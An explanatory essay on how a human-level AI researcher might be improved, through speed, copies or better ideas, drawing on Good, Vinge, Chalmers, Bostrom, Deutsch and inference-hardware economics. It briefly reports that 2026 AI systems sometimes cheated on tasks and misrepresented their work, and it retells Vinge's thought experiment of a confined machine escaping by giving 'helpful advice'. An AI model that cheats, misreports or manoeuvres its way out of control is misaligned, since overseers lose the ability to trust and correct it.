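# From human-level to superhuman AI research: faster thinking or new ideas?

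## What counts as an AI better than humans at research?

A research AI is a system that does the work of a scientist or engineer. It proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Research on AI itself draws the most attention, because a system that is good at it could help to build its own successor. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already give their own models a large part of this work, while people still choose the direction. If one of these companies had a system as good as a capable human researcher, building a substantially better one might be easy or very hard, depending a good deal on what "better" means. The company could make the system think faster, run more copies of it, or build one that has better ideas, which may be a different kind of problem.

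The question grew out of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument begins with a machine already far above any human, though, and so skips the step from a machine that equals a good researcher to one that leaves everybody behind. Good did keep speed apart from other abilities: machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people had it in imagination. He expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, and still thought that an ultraintelligent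 machine would have to do a great many things in parallel. (He also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the year 2000.)

### What AI researchers do

Most AI research follows some version of a cycle of proposing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model, a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time, would get better at mathematics if its training data contained fewer duplicate documents. The researcher writes code to remove the duplicates, trains one small model on the cleaned data and another on the original, and compares their scores. If the model trained on the cleaned data scores higher, the researcher decides whether to pay for a test on a larger model. If it scores lower, the researcher has to work out whether the idea was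 wrong or the code had a bug.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide the cycle between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and collect data. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run for faults and fixing them.

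Experiments run on expensive chips and use more of a company's research computing than final training runs do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12% and 23%. Budgets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Even so, no company can test every idea its staff think of, so someone has to choose. Researchers call skill at choosing the right questions and experiments "research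 taste". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step, so researchers use taste throughout their daily work as well as in planning the year.

A human-level research AI can do every part of this job about as well as a competent human researcher. It has to cover the whole job and also do each part well enough. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The system covers the whole research cycle, but workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and one accepted workshop paper is some way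 short of a competent researcher's output. An AI that programs better than any human but cannot tell a promising experiment from a dull one also falls short, because it cannot do every part of the job.

Three levels of AI capability from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, help to place the definition. An "automated coder" can replace a project's entire coding staff. A "superhuman AI researcher" can automate the research as well, though despite the name, its research taste only has to match that of the best human. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human on the project by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median one. Human-level research AI falls between the first and second levels, and the third is a reasonable picture of "substantially better".

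No system had reached human level in this sense by September 2026, judging by the evidence surveyed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). By then, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best could finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In March 2026, AI systems handled 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely by themselves, with people giving only broad oversight; by August they handled 26%. But these systems sometimes cheated on tasks or misrepresented their work, and GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve, if slowly. Two months later, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judged in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies were close to handing the execution of research over to AI entirely.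 People still set the higher-level direction and made the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

A list of human research tasks is the best available measure of whether an AI has reached human level, but it is a poorer guide to what a much better researcher would spend its time on. As Epoch AI points out, future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and some tasks on the list, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, may exist only because humans need them.

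### Speed, copies and quality

A hypothetical lab has 100 AI researchers, each about as good as a competent human. It has enough chips for 500 experiments a year, and one in ten leads to a usable improvement, so the lab makes 50 improvements a year. These numbers are invented to make it easier to see what each kind of change does.

First the lab makes its researchers ten times faster. This is a speed-up, meaning that they do the same thinking in less time but the range of ideas they can come up with stays the same. Analysis that took ten weeks now takes one, even if each step depends on the one before. An experiment that occupies the chips for a month still takes a month. Unless the lab can make its experiments use less compute, it can also still run only 500 of them, so the researchers spend much of the saved time waiting or thinking harder about which 500 to run.

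Forecasters sometimes define an AI's speed by how quickly it finishes tasks, rather than how quickly it writes or "thinks". In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario from 2025, an AI coder works at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer if its tasks take a thirtieth of the time. An AI could meet that definition by making fewer mistakes, or by splitting a job among several instances of itself.

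Now suppose the lab keeps the original speed and runs 1,000 researchers. These copies, instances of one AI working in parallel, add labour without making any one of them faster or better. The lab gets the same total hours of thinking per week as it did from the speed-up, but it does not get the ten-week analysis in one week, because the 900 extra researchers cannot start step five until somebody has finished step four, and some of them will duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this heavily when they compare imaginary AI companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. As a deliberately harsh guess, they in effect assume that a fiftyfold increase in staff, from 4,000 people to 200,000, provides only about three times as much labour.

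Copies of an AI researcher are nearly free once the first instance exists. Chan and colleagues estimate how many a single company could run. OpenAI has enough chips for inference (running trained models) to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives some 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which may well be false for the first one. The same chips could instead run fewer copies at higher speed. In the scenario Greenblatt and Lifland describe, ten Nvidia H100 chips run either one researcher at fifty times human speed or about fifty researchers at human speed.

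Finally, the lab could keep the same number of researchers working at the same speed but make them better at choosing experiments, so that two in ten pay off. It would then make 100 improvements a year with the same chips and the same hours of thought. This is a quality improvement, meaning that the AI reaches better ideas or decisions from the same amount of thinking. A researcher with ten times as long to consider a choice will often choose better too, but that gain counts as speed. Higher quality might also produce an idea that none of the original 100 researchers would have had in any amount of time. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

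Most scenarios change all three together. Chan and colleagues expect automation to yield a "larger, smarter, and faster" workforce. The automated company that Greenblatt and Lifland imagine has fifty times the staff of an ordinary one, fifty times the working time per person, and only world-class staff. That may be realistic, but two people can agree that such a company would make progress twenty times faster and still disagree about which of the three changes caused the speedup.

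### Better thinking without new ideas, and the reverse

People often treat two questions about the next research AI as one. The first is whether it thinks faster than its predecessor or thinks better. The second is whether building it takes a conceptual advance, meaning a new idea that changes how people approach a problem, or only more tuning and application of known methods.

A company can build a model that thinks better without anyone having a new idea. It can do a larger training run, using last year's method with more data and more chips, and get a model that solves problems the old one could not. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws capability as a line that rises with training computation. The bigger model will often run more slowly than the old one on the same chips, so quality can go up while speed goes down.

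Conversely, speculative decoding was a new, if modest, idea that only made language models faster. A language model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The checking rule ensures that the output follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had worked alone.

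Other ideas are harder to classify. Anthropic gives two examples of the rare insights that reshape the field: the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind current frontier models, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Mixture-of-experts mainly saves computation. A company can use the saving to give quicker answers or to run a larger, more capable model, so whether the idea produces a faster thinker or a better one depends on that choice.

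The distinction matters to whether an AI without great originality could create something better than itself. Anthropic holds that most progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, an AI that excels only at routine work could build a successor with better judgement than its own. But Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that the field might then need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. AISafety.info, an introductory website, compares such a step to the leap in the power of bombs after the Manhattan Project.

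### Software, hardware and effective compute

Both routine work and new ideas can improve an AI through hardware or software. Hardware progress means more and better chips. Software progress, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines it, covers better algorithms, data and training techniques, which let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training roughly every four and a half months. A company can also use an improved model in the next round of research almost at once, whereas new chips and the factories to make them take years. This speed is why people are interested in whether software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating.

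Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a new training method is three times as efficient as the old one, meaning it reaches the same capability with a third of the computation. If the company also doubles the computation in its next training run, its effective compute rises sixfold. The new model should be about as capable as one trained by the old method with six times the original computation.

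Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it has two limitations. First, an efficiency gain usually varies with scale. The Transformer, for instance, gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs, so a calculation that works at one scale can mislead at another. Second, effective compute describes training, while some software improvements make a finished model cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues treat the two cases separately in their model of automated research. If the cost of running an AI halves, the same chips support twice as many copies. If the cost of training halves, the company gets a more capable AI instead of more copies. To put both cases in the same equation, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Nobody has measured how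 many extra researchers a given improvement in capability is worth.

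## Is better thinking more than faster thinking?

If a better researcher is only a faster one, any gain in the quality of an AI's thinking would be equivalent to some number of extra hours of work, and a company short of good ideas could compensate by running its AI for longer. But if a mind can never reach some ideas, however long it works, extra hours won't always help. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this long before anyone had a research AI to measure, so much of the dispute relies on thought experiments.

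### Vinge's dog and Chalmers's two explosions

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether people could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being in its place, confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape. The prisoner is no cleverer than anyone else but has far more time to think, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity".

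"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, but gave the example of "running a dog mind at very high speed." At a million times normal speed, a thousand years of a dog's life would pass in about nine hours, and Vinge plainly expected them to produce no human insight. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, Vinge also doubted that a human mind could use unlimited time. Unless its capacity grew, within a few millennia it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person.

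In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated two arguments that people often combine. The first is for a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. After the first doubling, the AIs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would end the process well before then. The designers never get smarter. The second argument is for Good's intelligence explosion, in which the machines get more intelligent and need not get faster. Chalmers calls the two explosions "logically independent", though they would work well together.

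In his three-premise argument for the intelligence explosion, Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. AI will one day exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each premise has a rough time limit and an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. The second premise is close to the question of how hard it is to improve on a human-level research AI. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will probably build the first AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation, which copies a particular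 brain in software, does not look extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. A company whose first research AI was an emulation could run it on faster chips or run many copies, but might still have no obvious way to make it think better.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

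Chalmers assumes, without arguing for it, that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) gives a reason for a similar view. Wilks argues that enough parallel hardware can always provide more speed, whereas recognising a pattern takes a large memory and a good way of searching it. The point about memory is reasonable, but parallel hardware, like extra copies, can't speed up work that has to happen in order.

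### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered groups of minds as well as faster and better ones. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". These match speed-ups, copies and quality improvements, except that Bostrom describes finished systems far above the human level, while an improvement can be any size.

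Speed is the easiest of the three to picture. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom in which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend drop a teacup and has time to read a couple of scientific papers before it lands. Bostrom has the fall last several hours for that mind, though from a height of one metre it would last about 75 minutes. Quality is harder to picture because the phrase "qualitatively smarter" does not explain what the difference in quality is. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it.

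The notes also compare collective intelligence with speed. A group has to split its task into parts that members can do at the same time, and spend effort communicating. A person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only slightly faster than one. So a fast mind should be able to do anything that a comparable group can. Groups benefit from members who know different things and think in different ways, but a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

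Bostrom thinks the differences between the forms of superintelligence need not last. They have different "direct reach", meaning that each is especially good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast enough mind could work out how to build a better one. If that is right, a company that has only speed will eventually get quality too, although Vinge's sped-up dog never would.

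### The case that a better mind is only a faster one

A machine can do any computation, however complicated, by repeating very simple steps, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving to the next. Turing showed this in 1936 with an imaginary machine that does nothing else. A person with a pen and enough paper can follow the same steps. If a superhuman research AI is a program, then a person could in principle work through it by hand and arrive at the same brilliant results. On this argument, the person needs only enough time and paper to match the AI. The time needed would be very long, because a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, which would take a person more than 6,000 years at one operation a second.

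David Deutsch, a physicist who founded quantum computation, holds the strongest version of this view. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejects the worry that machines might one day surpass humans as far as humans surpass insects. He argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other, so human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, limited only by speed and memory. Technology can remove those limits too, because people could use the same fast hardware to speed up their own thinking.

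In addition to his argument about hardware, Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. He made this argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in response to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that human brains are not built to grasp, much as apes' brains are not built for quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that if a special part of the brain produces mathematical insight, that part is itself a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals, so a person who lacked the part could have the device fitted.

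Patel objected that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they too could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain damage. He thinks they lack knowledge and a culture that prepares them for it, much as someone can wish to speak Mandarin but never want it enough to learn. On this view, we can't use Vinge's dog to draw conclusions about minds above our own. Humans can create explanations, while dogs only run elaborate inherited programs, and there is no further threshold to cross.

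The argument is serious, but it proves less about research than it seems to. In a comment on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that a kindergarten child could learn the symbol manipulations of basic logic, and so could carry out any operation a computer performs, without knowing what any of it was for. The same goes for the person with pen and paper, who supplies only the labour. The ideas are in the program, which somebody still has to write. Deutsch does claim more than this, since a universal explainer understands as well as calculates, but it is hard to see how anyone could check. As a reader notes in another comment on the post, if there were something humans could not think of, they could not think of it to use as a counterexample.

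*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) attacks Deutsch's view more directly, arguing that he confuses what a mind could do in theory with what it does in practice. Two computers can both be universal, but they aren't equally capable if one has a thousand times the memory. The essay adds that a radically augmented human would be a different kind of intelligence, so the possibility of augmentation doesn't show that humans as they are can match any other intelligence.

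Deutsch's own examples also support a distinction between speed and quality. Asked whether apes could have a fully human intellect, Deutsch said yes, if someone made intricate changes to their neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. Vinge had similarly said that if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, we might see something different. Both accept that the animal needs a different program before speed is useful. If differences between people are mostly differences in software, as Deutsch believes, then a company can get a better researcher by giving its AI better software, which is an improvement in quality whether or not the old AI could eventually have reached the same results.

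### What a better method does that speed cannot

For small problems, someone who thinks fast enough can do without a good method. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* retells a puzzle about two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour. A fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does it fly? The slow way is to work out each leg of the flight (12 miles, then 2.4, and so on) and sum the infinite series. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. In the story, somebody puts the puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann, who answers at once. The questioner assumes he used the quick way, but he had summed the series.

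Larger problems can take impractically long to solve. Deutsch told Patel that nobody could solve certain travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe. In these problems, a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. The obvious method is to add up the length of every possible tour and keep the shortest. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Each tour has *n* distances to add, so the method takes *n*!/2 steps in total.

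The mathematicians Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method in 1962. Suppose two partial routes start at home, pass through the same ten cities in different orders and end in the same place. The salesman has the same choices from there either way, so the longer route can't be part of the best tour, and the method discards it along with every tour that begins with it. The method keeps only the shortest route for each set of cities and each endpoint, building up from small sets to large ones. This takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. The times below are for a computer that does a billion steps a second.

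| Cities | Steps to try every tour | Steps with Held–Karp | Time to try every tour | Time with Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 800 | under a microsecond | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 1.8 million | 102,400 | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 15 | 650 billion | 7.4 million | 11 minutes | 7 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 420 million | 39 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 25 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 21 billion | 246 million years | 21 seconds |

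A million-fold speed-up cuts the time to try every tour of 25 cities from 246 million years to 246 years, which is still far longer than the 21 seconds Held–Karp takes without the speed-up. When trying every tour, the faster computer can handle only about four more cities in the same amount of time. Someone doing one Held–Karp step a second with pen and paper would solve the 25-city problem in under 700 years, while a computer working a billion times faster than that person would need 246 million years to try every tour.

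Held–Karp's advantage over trying every tour grows with the number of cities, so it can't be described as a single speed-up. With five cities it is slower, with ten it is about 18 times faster, and with 25 it is hundreds of trillions of times faster. A speed-up has the same effect on every calculation, whereas a better method changes which problems are practical and can cut a task from millennia to minutes.

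Deutsch could reasonably reply that a fast enough thinker would discover the better method. Held and Karp found it at ordinary human speed, and a human-level AI with a thousand years to work on the problem would very likely find it too. But speed only helps if the thinker already has some sense of where to look. A thinker without it could try every possible program in turn, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long. Running a million times faster would let it search programs only about 20 bits longer, which is two or three characters of text.

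Deutsch's account of prehistory challenges the idea that thinking time alone is enough. He argues that early humans had brains capable of creative thought but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. They had an enormous amount of time to think, and what changed later was how people used it.

Research is not a travelling-salesman problem, and even better methods become impractical as problems grow. Held–Karp needs almost as many steps for 70 cities as trying every tour needs for 25. How much a better thinker would add to AI research depends on how many shortcuts researchers are currently missing. Second Thoughts suggests that a superintelligent AI might be anywhere from three to a thousand times as productive as people at this work. The low figure applies if progress needs a long run of small results before anyone could spot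 the next breakthrough, and the high figure applies if people routinely overlook breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have. Smaller advantages also multiply. If one researcher's plan has twice as many steps as another's, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long.

### Can enough copies replace one outstanding researcher?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) asks how many first-year computer-science students it would take to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that some number of students would be enough, because it adds up all research effort into a single quantity. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and builds a growth model that separates the share of research tasks an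 AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them.

Tadepalli doesn't argue the point at length, and it isn't obvious. Suppose each student has a one-in-a-million chance of having an idea as good as one of Radford's. Then the chance that at least one student has such an idea is 63% with a million students and 95% with three million. If each student's chance is zero, adding more students won't help, but the chance is probably above zero for some ideas.

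Finding the good idea among the bad ones is a bigger problem. A million students produce a million proposals, and students who can't have the good idea themselves may not recognise it when another student does. A lab that can run 500 experiments a year would need 2,000 years to test them all, while Radford might pick a promising one out of the first few dozen. This fits Bostrom's description, quoted by Chen, of collective intelligence as doing best on problems that people can split into parts, solve in parallel and verify independently. If answers are easy to check, as when a computer can check a mathematical proof, a crowd of mediocre researchers can make a lot of progress. But when each check takes a month on expensive chips, the crowd needs the taste to choose which proposals to test, which it doesn't gain by adding members.

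Copies of an AI have a further disadvantage compared with students because they all share the same training. A million students have different backgrounds and will make different mistakes, but if one copy of a model would never consider an idea, the other copies may not either. Extra time can also help students in a way that extra numbers can't, since one student may become an excellent researcher after ten more years, while ten students with one year each are still beginners. An AI gains from extra time in this way only if it can keep learning as it works.

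History offers only weak support for Tadepalli. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observes that the world may have a thousand times as many trained composers as it did in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. Deutsch likewise thinks that population has never been the biggest influence on progress, and compares ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. But another commenter asks how many times anyone could expect physicists to invent general relativity. If there are only so many great discoveries to make in a period, and people make the easy ones first, a larger population will make fewer per person even if its members are just as able.

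### Is there a superhuman way to ask questions?

Some people doubt that research has a superhuman level. The blog post *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis* predicts that AI will reach the level of a professional researcher and stop there. It argues that science advances through remarkable ideas, such as relativity or the gene-editing method CRISPR, which came from someone seeing a problem in a new way. Nobody knows what the right question is until someone asks it, so there is "no superhuman version of asking the right question". By this argument, a "superhuman researcher" might be a category error, like a superhuman coin-tosser.

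The premise is fair. Deutsch similarly says that the search for understanding has no fixed objective and that people create and revise their objectives as they go. But people can still rank researchers afterwards by the questions they asked. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, the equivalence of mass and energy, and explanations of Brownian motion and the photoelectric effect. Second Thoughts reports a general feeling among physicists that somebody else would eventually have found special relativity, whereas general relativity, which no observation of the time required, might have waited until much later. An AI that regularly asked questions like Einstein's decades before any human would have asked them would be a superhuman researcher in the ordinary sense, and people could recognize this without knowing the questions beforehand.

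The blogger partly concedes this by wondering whether a thousand copies of a professional-level AI might come up with remarkable ideas more often, just by covering more ground. If they could, then researchers have such ideas at some rate, and an AI could in principle exceed the human rate. The blogger also claims, more narrowly, that language models learn the patterns in their training data and that truly new ideas fall outside those patterns. That could be true of current systems even if a superhuman researcher is possible, and people can test it by examining the ideas these systems produce.

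## How much faster can hardware make an AI think?

A company can make its AI think faster by running the same model on hardware that produces tokens faster. Current models do much of their thinking in text before they answer, so tokens per second is a reasonable measure of how fast they think. In 2026, speeds ranged from about 70 tokens per second for a leading model on an ordinary service to about 17,000 for a small, old model on a chip that can run only that model.

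### Why a language model has a top speed

*LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that a language model produces one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can't start on its hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth. For each token, the chip has to calculate with all the active weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network that the model uses for that token. They take up too much space to fit beside the arithmetic circuits, so most AI chips keep them in separate memory and fetch them again for every token.

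Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights of one byte each, or 100 GB, and runs on a chip whose memory delivers 8 TB per second, as on a recent high-end Nvidia chip. The chip has to read all of these weights to produce each token, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, so it can give one user at most 80 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, about 200 billion operations, takes only 0.05 milliseconds on a chip that does 4,000 trillion operations per second. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their number would barely increase the speed. For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates how much hardware research agents need from memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, rather than from arithmetic speed.

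Fetching less data for each token raises the limit. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would double it to 160 tokens per second, though rounding the weights too coarsely makes the model worse. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce fetching, because they use only some of their weights for each token. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for cloud computing, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights but uses only 5.13 billion for each token, so the chip fetches less than a twentieth of the model.

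Some models don't generate tokens one at a time. Google's DiffusionGemma, a fairly small model with 26 billion weights, drafts many tokens at once and then refines them together. *What Changed in AI Infra* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that it runs at about 1,000 tokens per second on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip.

### Why fast thinking costs more

The idle arithmetic circuits are useful if many people want answers at the same time, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every user's next token. Engineers call this batching. In the example above, the chip could serve about 250 users before the arithmetic took as long as the fetching. *token economics* (2026) compares the process to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds with 2,000 to 3,000 tokens on board. Each user gets one token per train, or 50 per second, while the rack of chips produces more than 100,000 per second.

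Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* works through an example in which 64 people share a model with 69.3 GB of weights, running on chips whose memory delivers 6.7 TB per second. To generate one token for each person, the chips have to fetch the weights and 16.1 GB of intermediate results stored for the 64 conversations. This takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each person gets about 78 tokens per second, and the total is 4,255 per second after allowing for the time spent reading prompts. If 63 of the users left, the same formula would give the remaining one about 96 tokens per second. That person's AI would think about a quarter faster, but each token would cost around 44 times as much.

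So on ordinary chips, a company can't trade copies for speed as freely as Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario assumes. Going from 64 copies to one would make the remaining copy only slightly faster, unless the company also changed how it ran the model.

It could, for instance, split the model across several chips, so that each one fetches only part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results before they can continue. Suppose the 100 GB model has 100 layers of calculation, the chips exchange results twice per layer, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. The exchanges would add 2 milliseconds to the time each token takes.

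| Chips | Time to fetch weights | Time to exchange results | Tokens per second for one user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 2 ms | 281 | 35 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 2 ms | 456 | 7 |

Eight chips make the model three and a half times faster, but going from eight to 64 adds only about another 60%. Even with unlimited chips, the exchanges would keep the speed below 500 tokens per second. The 10-microsecond delay is an assumption, but the pattern agrees with Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, which identifies this kind of delay as a critical bottleneck. Erdil's paper of the same name (2025) models memory, arithmetic and network limits together, and searches for the fastest set-up at each cost per token.

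Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, produces more tokens per fetch. Suppose the small model takes 2 milliseconds to guess four tokens, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. A pass then yields 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model always supplies itself, and the speed on a single chip rises from 80 to about 230 tokens per second. If each chance is only 50%, the speed rises to about 130. The gain is therefore larger for predictable text, so routine code probably benefits more than an unusual argument. The gain also shrinks with large batches, because the chip has less spare computing capacity for checking guesses.

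SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives costs from July 2026 for running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights. To provide each user with 200 tokens per second, a large cloud company would pay $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips and $5.92 on its GB200 system. Those figures are for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Research agents have much longer sessions, and on a test that replays long agent sessions, none of the four systems with results could reach 200 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis explains elsewhere that long conversations take up more of the chips' memory because the stored results for each one keep growing.

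Nvidia advertises up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its new Vera Rubin system than from the older GB300, but that figure compares the two on the same agent test at the same speed, 160 tokens per second per user. The ratio is so high partly because that speed is close to the GB300's maximum, and a system near its limit can serve very few users at once.

### Chips designed for speed

A more radical solution is to keep the weights on the same chip as the arithmetic, which makes fetching them much faster. On-chip memory is bulky, so each chip holds little, and even a mid-sized model needs dozens or hundreds of chips. Groq built its chips this way. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion, and announced its own Groq 3 chip in March 2026, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Groq's cloud service runs Google's Gemma 4 31B at up to 3,431 tokens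 per second, according to Hart's *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (2026).

Cerebras, another American company, reduces the need to split models by making a much bigger chip. Manufacturers usually cut a disc of silicon, or wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras makes a single chip from almost the whole wafer. In *28th August 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that the chip was 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 GB of memory on board, and that an early version of the service ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 450 tokens per second. By October 2026, Hart put the company's newest system at 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second on a Llama model of the same size. Gains like this come from better software as well as better chips.

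A research AI would probably be large, so speeds measured on small models are a poor guide to how fast it could run. In August 2026 Cerebras began running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers at up to 750 tokens per second. According to the Cerebras announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), this is 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and five times that of Opus 4.8 in its own fast mode, which implies about 70 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but it suggests that special hardware can currently run a leading model roughly ten times faster than an ordinary service does.

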